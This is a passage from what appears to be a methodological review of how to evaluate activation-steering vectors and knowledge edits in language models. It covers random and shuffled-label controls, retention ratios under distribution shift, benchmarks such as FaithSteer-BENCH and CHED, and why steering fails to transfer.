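| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
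| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

These results are good evidence that the behaviour depended on the direction of the vector. But the controls may still have changed the behaviour, even though their averages were near zero. Raj counted a change as positive when it matched the intended change, which was sometimes an increase in the behaviour and sometimes a decrease. A disturbance that always reduced sycophancy would count as a success when the aim was to reduce it and as a failure when the aim was to increase it, so the two would largely cancel out.

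Kelkar and colleagues reported each direction separately and found such a disturbance. In Qwen 3 32B, their vector against sycophancy lowered the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by 1.97 on a log-probability scale, while ten random vectors of the same strength lowered it by an average of 1.10. In Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 0.88 and 0.22.

The random vectors in Qwen also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so a single one would have been a poor control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one, which lowered the rate of the targeted outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the real vector raised the rate by 23.7 points compared with the random vector, but by only about 17 compared with no steering. Reporting both comparisons shows how much of the gap comes from the random vector's own effect.

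### SteerCheck and the shuffled-label problem

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined how much these controls can establish. The researchers steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and measured the change in logit difference on 128 questions. They compared the steering vector with 960 control directions, all adjusted to cause about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. A third of the control directions were random, a third came from shuffled labels, and the rest were random combinations of the eight main directions in which the activations varied. The researchers fixed their decision rules before seeing the results.

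The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Stronger than the real vector | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The p-value is the number of controls at least as strong as the real vector, plus one, divided by the total number of controls plus one. With 320 controls, none as strong as the real vector, it is 1/321, or 0.003. Testing against three families of controls raises the risk of a false positive, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the last by one, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. At a threshold of 0.01, the vector beat the first two families but not the shuffled labels. Raj's study used only 20 controls, so no p-value could be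 lower than 1/21, or 0.048, and Raj therefore presents those comparisons as descriptive. Software such as *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction to every comparison between models, which prevents researchers from correcting only the ones they choose to report.

The shuffled vectors were hard to beat because many of them still pointed in roughly the same direction as the real one. Cosine similarity measures this. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a similarity to the real vector above 0.5, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. The random directions were almost perpendicular to the real vector.

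To see why, suppose every question pair gave exactly the same difference between its positive and negative answers. Swapping the labels of some pairs would change the length of the average difference and perhaps reverse its direction, so rescaling it would give the original vector or its exact opposite. Real pairs are not identical, but they have enough in common for a weaker version of this effect. Luo and colleagues show that adding more pairs does not necessarily help, and they found substantial similarity in all 21 combinations of data, model and layer they checked.

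The same thing probably happened in Raj's study, where the shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average but were the hardest control to beat. A vector that fails to beat this control may therefore still be specific to its behaviour, and researchers who use it should report how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one.

Luo and colleagues' results also show that outperforming random directions is not enough to establish that a vector represents the concept it is named after. Random directions produced 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect on average, and directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73 per cent. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so its direction clearly mattered, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well.

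The full test also required the vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked least well, and the vector failed this part against all three families of controls. Nobody knows how often this part would reject a good vector, but vectors that made two models continue English text in French did pass it. Even those results did not hold when the analysis allowed for the labels within a pair being slightly less than interchangeable.

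### Correcting the user or merely disagreeing

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy can appear to succeed by making the model disagree with every user. To test for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method, which is the result a paper on such a vector would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right.

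Human raters judged the free text of one of the two models more favourably. Steering raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points, without reducing accuracy when the user was right, but the gain in Qwen was less than 2 points. Tests for other behaviours can likewise include prompts on which a crude version of the behaviour would be wrong.

### The unsteered model and the prompt

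Every comparison also needs the unsteered model, run on the same questions with the same prompt template. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gets this baseline by running its steering code at strength zero. The model always picks its most likely token, so any difference between the baseline responses and the original ones must come from the software or the copy of the model.

Comparing a steering vector with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour shows whether the vector is worth using. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that no activation method expressed the concept more than their main prompt baseline without causing more side effects. In other comparisons, the better method depends on the target. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting did best on AxBench's concepts, but the paper's own steering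 method did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. Across all its trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

For a fair comparison, researchers should give the prompt and the vector a similar search on the validation data and freeze both before the test. If they search 110 settings for the vector but write only one prompt, the comparison favours the vector. Rewording the prompt after seeing the test results gives it an unfair advantage.

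## Testing a fixed intervention on new kinds of input

After fixing a vector, layer and strength, an evaluator tests them on inputs unlike those used to choose them. The result depends on how the new inputs differ and on how the evaluator calculates the share of control that remains. From the same four scores, one published formula gives a retention of 86 per cent and another gives 26 per cent.

### Changing one thing

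A shifted test is easiest to interpret when each new question is an altered copy of an old one, as in the work of Tan and colleagues. One of their datasets tests whether a model believes that humans are not watching it, by asking whether it would agree with statements about working in secret. In the plain version, the system prompt tells the model to be helpful, honest and concise. The shifted versions add one sentence telling the model that it believes humans are watching it, or that it believes they are not. The statement, the two answers and the target answer stay the same.

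When the inputs change, the target has to keep its meaning as well as its wording. For example, if a sycophancy test replaces mistaken users with users who are right, disagreeing with them becomes an error. The test then measures a different goal, so it gives little evidence of whether control over the original goal survived.

A usable test needs five steps.

1. Name the feature that will change, such as the language, and write a new version of each test question that differs only in that feature.
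2. Have someone check that the target answer still shows the target behaviour.
3. Keep the vector, layer, strength, judge and scoring rule as they were.
4. Run the model on both versions of the questions, with and without the intervention, which gives four scores.
5. Check that the unsteered model can do the task at all in its new form.

The unsteered runs in step 4 can also reveal mistakes in the new prompts. Tan and colleagues list the sentences they added for each dataset, and one pair looks reversed. The dataset concerns the belief that AI is not an existential threat to humanity, but the sentence meant to encourage this belief states that AI is very likely to pose such a threat. If the unsteered model scored lower with this sentence than without it, that would reveal the mistake.

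Combinations of changes are worth testing after the individual changes, because real inputs usually differ in more than one way. A vector might work on Chinese prompts and on free text separately but fail on free text in Chinese.

### Three ratios for retention

Let $U$ be the unsteered model's score and $S$ the steered model's, with subscripts for the original (clean) and shifted inputs. Ding and colleagues divide one steered score by the other:

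$$R_{\text{level}} = \frac{S_{\text{shift}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

Yang and colleagues, in their evaluation suite SteerScope, divide one gain by the other:

$$R_{\text{gain}} = \frac{S_{\text{shift}}-U_{\text{shift}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-U_{\text{clean}}}$$

Tan and colleagues compare the old vector with one built from the new data:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{s(v_{\text{clean}},\,D_{\text{shift}})}{s(v_{\text{shift}},\,D_{\text{shift}})}$$

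Here $s$ is their steerability slope, $D_{\text{shift}}$ is the shifted test data, and $v_{\text{clean}}$ and $v_{\text{shift}}$ are vectors built from clean and shifted prompts.

Suppose a model gives the target answer an average probability of 0.59 on clean inputs without steering, 0.78 on clean inputs with steering, and 0.67 on shifted inputs with steering. The level ratio is 0.67/0.78, or 86 per cent. Unlike the level ratio, the gain ratio also depends on the average probability on shifted inputs without steering.

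| Unsteered score on shifted inputs | Gain on shifted inputs | Level ratio | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 86% | 89% |
| 0.59 | 0.08 | 86% | 42% |
| 0.62 | 0.05 | 86% | 26% |
| 0.67 | 0.00 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.70 | −0.03 | 86% | −16% |

The level ratio cannot get close to zero in a test with two answer options, because a model that guesses still gives the target an average probability of 0.50. If the shift destroyed control and left the model guessing, the level ratio would be 0.50/0.78, or 64 per cent. The ratio also makes weak interventions look more robust than they are. A vector that raised the score from 0.50 to 0.52 and had no effect after the shift would have a level ratio of 96 per cent.

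The unsteered model's score on the shifted prompts limits the gain ratio. If that score is already 0.90, steering can add at most 0.10, so in this example the ratio cannot exceed 53 per cent even if steering works perfectly. The ratio is also unstable when the clean gain is small, as in Raj's tests across subjects. Yang and colleagues therefore report it only for methods with a clean gain of at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Tan and colleagues exclude cases with a baseline slope below 0.25 for the same reason.

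Comparing the old vector with one built from the shifted prompts helps to show whether the old vector transfers poorly or the shifted prompts are harder to steer. Suppose the old vector has a slope of 1.2 on clean prompts and 0.6 on shifted ones. If the new vector also has a slope of 0.6 on the shifted prompts, the old one steers them just as well, and the prompts are harder to steer. If the new vector reaches 1.5, the old one achieves only 40 per cent of that slope. Tan and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to the length of the baseline vector, since a longer vector would otherwise appear to steer better at the same strength.

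A paper can report whichever ratio suits its purpose, as long as it also reports the underlying scores. The ratio's confidence interval should reflect uncertainty in both the numerator and the denominator, which means resampling the questions and recalculating both each time.

### FaithSteer-BENCH and its three gates

FaithSteer-BENCH, published by Ding and colleagues in March 2026, tries to turn these tests into a verdict. It fixes the vector and layer, chooses one strength per method on calibration data, and keeps that strength for all later tests. The chosen strength was 1 for Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), while for the other methods it was 20 in most models and 2 in Gemma-7B.

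They then apply six kinds of stress:

- Role: a preamble tells the model that an independent AI governance body is testing whether steering vectors work.
- Standpoint: a rule, stated before and after the question, tells the model to take a position, for example never to coordinate with other AI systems.
- Template: the answers carry the labels 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
- Translation: the question is in Chinese.
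- Encoding: the question is in Base64, which rewrites text as an unreadable string of letters, digits and a few symbols.
- Scarce data: the researchers rebuild the vector from 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the original examples.

Testing with scarce data is useful for measuring how much data a method needs, but it applies a new vector to the old inputs, so it does not belong with the other five.

An intervention has to pass three gates.

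| Gate | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Control on clean inputs | Target probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's; accuracy up by at least 0.05; variance of at most 0.020 |
| Other abilities | Average accuracy on four benchmarks down by no more than 0.02 |
| Control under stress | Level ratio of at least 0.80 under the worst stress |

Ding and colleagues chose these thresholds by looking at results on separate development data, so each pass or fail partly reflects their judgement of what is acceptable.

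Only the refusal dataset was tested under all six stresses, using two methods on four models. ITI, the second method, trains a linear classifier to separate positive from negative activations and steers perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The last column below is based on the paper's ratios for each stress except Base64.

| Model | Method | Unsteered | Steered | Worst level ratio | Worst without Base64 |
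|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 64% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 72% | 86% |

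All eight settings failed the first of the three gates. CAA passed the test of other abilities and ITI failed it in every model. Only CAA in Gemma-7B passed the stress test.

That single pass is an artefact of the level ratio. Gemma's steered score on clean inputs was only 0.58, so even if control had been lost completely and the model were guessing, its score of 0.50 would give a ratio of 86 per cent and pass. Its actual score under Base64 was 0.48. ITI had a higher clean score in the same model and fell to a similar level (0.46), but it failed, largely because of that higher starting score. Any intervention with a clean score of 0.625 or less can pass this gate even when the model is guessing.

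The first gate prevents this by requiring a clean score of 0.70, but the third gate is still lenient. An intervention that raised the score from 0.59 to 0.78 could pass even if the score fell to 0.63 under stress. If the unsteered model stayed at 0.59, only about a fifth of the gain would remain.

The Llama models failed the first gate because they gained too little, ending above 0.70 but starting at 0.65 or 0.67. CAA in Gemma gained enough but ended too low. The refusal accuracies on clean inputs are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that the test had 50 questions. If so, the required rise in accuracy amounts to three questions.

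Ding and colleagues define the variance requirement in two ways. Their overview of the metrics describes it as the variance, across questions, of the change in the target's probability. Their formula uses the variance of whether each answer was correct, scored 0 or 1. With an accuracy of $p$, the formula gives $p(1-p)$, which is 0.17 at the 0.78 accuracy that CAA reached in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The paper reports 0.05. It also reports 0.00 for every unsteered model, which makes sense only if the variance is of a change from the unsteered model. The published numbers therefore seem to follow the first definition. Under the second, an intervention would need an accuracy of about 98 per cent to meet the threshold.

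Even the first definition penalises uneven effects whether or not they are harmful. If a vector raises the target's probability by 0.4 on half the questions and has no effect on the rest, the variance is 0.04 and the vector fails, although it never lowers the probability. Reporting the share of inputs on which the vector lowers the target's probability would distinguish uneven help from harm.

Some of the clean figures also look wrong. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the five rows for hallucination are identical to those for corrigibility in all three metrics. The hallucination score of a vector based on principal component analysis also supposedly rises from 0.36 on clean inputs to between 0.60 and 0.70 under role, standpoint and template stress and with a tenth of the data. Copying the corrigibility figures into the hallucination rows by mistake would explain both problems. The clean scores of 0.59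 and 0.78 in the worked example come from those rows, and so does the fall to 0.67 under the role preamble. That fall should not count as evidence until the researchers have checked the figures.

### Can the model read the question?

The steered scores on Base64 questions were between 0.46 and 0.51 for both behaviours, both methods and all four models. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that steering is brittle even when the meaning of the input stays the same. But the meaning stays the same only for a model that can decode the text, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters may well be unable to decode a whole question without writing it out.

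The scores suggest that Llama-2-13B-Chat could not understand the encoded questions. Without steering, it gave the refusal answer a probability of 0.67 on ordinary questions. If it had still understood the encoded questions and only the steering had failed, its score should have fallen back to about 0.67. It fell to 0.48, as one would expect if the model could not tell which answer was which. A refusal vector cannot help a model choose the refusing answer if the model cannot identify that answer.

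To check whether a model can read encoded questions, the evaluator can encode easy factual questions and see whether the model answers them correctly. This is more informative than an unsteered run on the encoded test questions, where a score of 0.50 could come from a model that can't read them or from one that understands them and is undecided. If the model fails the factual questions, the encoding stress test measures its ability to decode, and the evaluator should drop the test for that model or use a lighter disguise, such as deliberate misspellings.

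Base64 produced the lowest ratio in all eight refusal settings, tied with standpoint stress in one. Without Base64, seven of the eight settings would pass the stress gate instead of one. They would still fail the first gate, so the overall verdict would not change. But the claim that they are brittle rests mostly on Base64 inputs, which the models may have been unable to decode.

The other stresses had mixed effects. With CAA, the role preamble raised the steered refusal score in Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86, but the preamble might have made the model more inclined to refuse even without the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steered score on Chinese questions was 0.56, below the unsteered score of 0.62 in English. Without an unsteered score in Chinese, it is impossible to tell how much of this difference is due to steering.

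### One added sentence

Tan and colleagues tested four combinations of prompts on their 40 datasets. In two, they built the vector from plain prompts and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message did the opposite.

The slopes on original and shifted prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B, so behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer. However, rank correlation compares only the order of the slopes, and it would be 1 even if every vector lost exactly half its effect. The average slope fell under the shifted prompts, particularly in Qwen, and some datasets had much higher or lower slopes than under the original prompts.

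Variation between individual inputs was about the same or slightly smaller under shift, but this is only partly reassuring because weaker steering tends to produce less variation of any kind.

Steering transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The rank correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and the ratio $R_{\text{new}}$ was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

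### Prompts in other languages

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a larger test of transfer from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used aligned translations of the same instructions, one strength per method, and an unsteered run in every language. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the target concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

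$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that clearly shows the concept but only loosely follows the instruction, with scores of 2, 1 and 2, gets 1.5. If it ignores the instruction altogether, it gets nothing. Yang and colleagues calculate the gain ratio from this overall score.

In Gemma-2-2B, 13 methods had a large enough gain in English for the ratio to be meaningful. The table shows five of them, with results averaged over the other four languages. A-PSR learns how strongly to steer at each token, HyperSteer generates a vector from a description of the concept with a separate network, and FLAS moves the activations in several steps with a network.

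| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Retention of overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

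For most methods, the concept appeared about as much in the other languages as in English, but the rest of the reply got worse. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods, although for one of them, full fine-tuning, the difference was only 0.001. Fluency fell more for nine. HyperSteer kept all of its concept gain but little more than half of its overall gain.

FLAS failed differently. Outside English, it lost more than half of its concept gain and its fluency loss nearly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.28, though its relevance loss was somewhat smaller.

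In the larger Gemma-2-9B, relevance fell more outside English than in English for 14 of the 15 methods with a reportable ratio. Retention was mostly higher than in the smaller model, at 76 per cent for HyperSteer and 88 per cent for the mean-difference vector. The highest retention, 123 per cent, was for a linear probe whose overall gain was only 0.21 in English and 0.26 elsewhere. The prompt retained 95 per cent of its English gain of 1.03. Choosing a method by retention alone would therefore favour the probe, even though its gain outside English was about a quarter of the prompt's.

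The cut-off at a gain of 0.1 also affects which methods are given a retention figure. One method based on principal components just passed, with a gain of 0.106 and a retention of 102 per cent. A similar method would have had a retention of 149 per cent, but its gain of 0.096 was just below the cut-off.

Nobody has established how well the judge rates replies in Korean or Italian. It would distort the gains if it were harsher only on damaged text in some languages. Being uniformly harsher on those languages would not distort them, because the same judge also rates the unsteered replies.

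### New questions and new writing tasks

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) replaced the underlying questions, which the studies so far had kept. They built mean-difference vectors from multiple-choice questions and first tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on held-out questions of the same kind. Steering increased the target behaviour at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, beyond which the models began to break down.

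They then wrote 540 questions meant to resemble real use, covering nine behaviours in two formats. Some asked the model to choose between two courses of action and explain its choice. Others were open-ended, such as a question about whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Averaged over the behaviours, steering made no obvious difference in either format or with either model, apart from a possible faint upward trend between strengths −2 and 2.

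Multiplying the two ratings may have hidden some control. If both run from 1 to 10, and steering raises the behaviour rating from 5 to 6 while coherence falls from 9 to 7.5, the product stays at 45. Averaging over nine vectors may have hidden more. Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours hardly respond to steering even on familiar prompts, so a few vectors could have transferred well without moving the average much.

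Hao and colleagues also tried the reverse. They built vectors from a single pair of written descriptions, such as one of seeking control over decisions and one of deferring to people, and tested them on the multiple-choice questions. These vectors also did poorly, although positive strengths moved the 70B model's answers in the right direction.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested 36 steering vectors for writing styles, including rhyme, sarcasm and emoji use. They built each vector from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and chose its layer and strength using similar questions. They then applied it to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models wrote summaries and emails from source documents.

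Many styles were weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headings transferred poorly in both models, but the style of a tweet became much stronger in both. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that a vector's effect depends on the context, and suggest that some styles feel less natural in an impersonal task such as summarising.

The experiment changed the task, the judge and the rating scale at once. GPT-4.1 mini rated answers to the everyday questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Plotting the two scores against each other, with a diagonal for perfect transfer, assumes that the middle and ends of one judge's scale match those of the other's. The tweet result shows why a comparison with unsteered texts would help. A summary is already short, so it may look more like a tweet than a long answer does, regardless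 of the vector's effect.

The starting scores are probably too high as well, because for each style the researchers tested each of up to about 20 combinations of layer and strength on five questions and kept the one that scored best. Part of the drop in scores would therefore appear even on new questions about coffee. Running both judges on both sets of texts, with and without steering, would show how much of the rest comes from the task.

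### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What changed | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One added sentence | Preference between two answer letters |
| Ding and colleagues | Preamble, labels, language or encoding | Probability of the target letter |
| Yang and colleagues | Language | Concept, relevance and fluency |
| Hao and colleagues | Questions, answer format and scoring | Behaviour multiplied by coherence |
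| Subbiah and colleagues | Task, judge and rating scale | Presence of the style |

The most favourable result comes from the study that made the smallest change. Tan and colleagues kept each question in the form used to build the vector, so the model still had to pick a letter at the same point in a nearly identical prompt. Hao and colleagues changed the subject, the answer format and the scoring method, and found almost no effect.

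The scores also differ in what can lower them. A score that includes coherence or relevance can fall while the target behaviour stays constant, as it did for HyperSteer. A preference between two letters cannot fall for this reason, because the model writes no text. Some of the disagreement about transfer is therefore about whether damage to the rest of the reply counts as a loss of control. For someone deploying the model it usually does, but reporting the components of the score separately lets readers decide.

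These results suggest that mean-difference vectors tolerate small changes to a familiar kind of question but become unreliable when the task is new. Nobody has yet tested this directly by increasing the distance from familiar inputs in steps and using the same score throughout. FaithSteer-BENCH comes closest, and adding an unsteered run for each stress would make its results much more informative.

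### Edited facts after other text

For edited facts, the most common shift is extra text before the question. Tests of editing usually pose the question alone, but a user may ask it in the middle of a conversation. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that adding a short instruction more than halved one method's score. Park and colleagues examined sentences that remind the model of the old fact.

The CHED benchmark puts a distracting sentence before the prompt that an edited model has to complete. The distracting words come from entities linked in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to the edit's subject, old answer or new answer. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, FIBA, the international basketball federation, is linked to the old answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote sentences of at most 20 words, each containing one of these words. CHED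 has 314,385 such sentences for 21,782 edits.

In a preliminary experiment with MEMIT, the success rate was 90.9 per cent with nothing before the prompt. The table shows the success rates when a sentence containing a linked word came before the prompt, by how often that word appears in the whole collection.

| Word linked to | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| Old answer | 72.7% | 88.0% |
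| New answer | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Rare words linked to the old answer did by far the most damage. A name such as FIBA suggests basketball, whereas "English" is linked to thousands of facts and suggests none in particular. Worst-case retention is 72.7/90.9, or 80 per cent. The level and gain ratios should be nearly the same, because an unedited model would hardly ever write the false new answer, though this would be less certain if the preceding sentence mentioned that answer.

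To build CHED, Park and colleagues compared, on 5,000 edits, six ways of choosing the words. They settled on rare words that are also close in meaning to the answer, because these disrupted the edits most. With these words, edits succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time when the words related to the old answer and 78.1 per cent when they related to the new one. CHED therefore measures resistance to distraction and will overstate how often edits fail in everyday conversation. The sentences are also somewhat artificial, with an average coherence of 3.4 out of 5 according to an LLM judge.

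The same sentence distracted the models more when it came from the user than when it appeared as the model's own earlier words. An evaluator should therefore keep the speaker the same as well as the text.

Park and colleagues also propose an editing method, CoRE, that prepares for such contexts. MEMIT computes its edits with short texts in front of the prompt, but these begin with neutral words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE begins them with the subject, the old answer or the new answer instead, and penalises differences between the model's internal states across these contexts. CoRE considerably reduced the loss of success on CHED. However, some CHED sentences contain the subject or one of the answers, so they resemble the data CoRE used to make the edit. The sentences built from linked words such as FIBA are a fairer test of whether its edits still work in a context it has not prepared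 for.

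## Diagnosing why control did not transfer

An intervention can lose its effect on new inputs for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Increasing the steering strength helps if a steering vector has become too small relative to the activations, but it only does more damage if the vector points the wrong way. Much of the evidence about causes is correlational, because researchers mostly compare existing datasets or models and rarely change the suspected cause on its own.

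### The behaviour may not lie along one direction

Contrastive Activation Addition adds the same vector to a model's activations for every input. If the model represents a behaviour along one direction in questions about money and another in questions about time, the average of the two directions may steer the behaviour poorly in both.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and Braun's thesis, which extends it, tested whether this explains why some behaviours are hard to steer. The researchers built a vector for each of 36 multiple-choice datasets and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Depending on the dataset, 3 to 50 per cent of test questions moved the wrong way.

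Two measurements on the examples used to build the vectors predicted which datasets would steer well:

- Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the final vector and the activation difference from each question.
- Separation is $d'$, the measure of distance relative to spread that Hundia and colleagues used to rank layers.

Datasets that scored higher on either had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The rank correlations were statistically significant.

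Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

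Braun acknowledges that these are correlations and that a coherent linear representation of the behaviour could produce both the agreement and the steerability. One of the thesis's experiments is another reason not to treat agreement as the cause. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts used to build the vectors made the differences agree much more closely, yet no type of prompt produced clearly better steering. An instruction repeated before every question probably gives all the differences a shared component that has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets that use the same type of prompt, but not for choosing between types of prompt.

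Braun also trained standard classifiers to look for better directions, and these separated the positive and negative examples almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun trained and tested each classifier on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

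The test questions came from the same datasets as the vectors, so these results explain why some behaviours are hard to steer even without a distribution shift. To diagnose why control did not transfer, an evaluator would have to measure agreement and separation on the new inputs. If both are low, no single vector is likely to work well. If both are high, a usable direction probably exists, but the old vector may not match it.

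Other geometric predictors are also limited. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features. In the condition with the strongest signal, a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour had a rank correlation of −0.49 with steerability, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model does not represent the concept for those prompts, but sorting the failures does not test that explanation.

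### The same strength may be a different dose

A steering vector of length 8 amounts to 20 per cent of an activation of length 40, but only 10 per cent of one of length 80. This matters because later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the vector makes up a smaller part of their input when the activation is longer. Raj therefore reports a relative strength alongside the raw one:

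$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the vector and $r$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the steering vector to the length of each activation it is added to, because a fixed strength could be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also scales by activation length, since activations are longer in larger models.

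A relative strength of 1, where the added vector is as long as the activation, is not a sensible default. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations in three neighbouring layers had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering directions had lengths of 33 to 59. Steering at that strength would have pushed the activations about seven times as far as any contrast in the data.

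We can also express the dose as an angle. If the vector of length 8 is perpendicular to the activation, it turns an activation of length 40 by about 11 degrees and one of length 80 by about 6. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much activation lengths vary in seven models, using ten collections of text that included news, code, stories and scientific papers. The table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean, measured three quarters of the way through each model and averaged over the collections.

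| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 89.6% | 8.8% | 126.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |

At the last prompt token, a nominal dose of 20 per cent would be about 18 to 22 per cent for most inputs in the instruction-tuned Llama. In Gemma, it would range from 13 to 42 per cent for inputs within one standard deviation of the mean. The very large figures for all prompt tokens are mainly due to the first token, whose activation has an unusually large norm in Llama and Qwen, so adding a vector there changes the activation's direction very little.

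The spread also depends on the text. In Gemma, it was 17 per cent for biomedical questions and 88 per cent for scientific papers. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it ranged only from 5 to 13 per cent. These figures describe variation within each collection, so they do not show whether the average length differs between collections such as news and code, which someone moving a vector from one to the other would need to know.

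Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments provide causal evidence that length and direction have different effects. They turned activations towards a concept by a fixed amount and varied only their length. With strong steering, making the activations 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The experiments did not test vectors that had failed on a new domain, so a change of dose is a plausible but unproven cause of such failures. This explanation is more plausible for Gemma than for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

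Interventions of equal size can affect outputs differently. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared suppressing one feature with suppressing several at once. Both changed the activation's length and direction by almost the same amount, but meaningless placeholder text appeared in 1 of 90 outputs when one feature was suppressed and in 4 of 12 when several were. The samples are small, but the difference is clear.

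### The method may depend on the model

A method can also rely on a mechanism that exists in the model its inventors studied but not in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that earlier papers had evaluated on only a few models.

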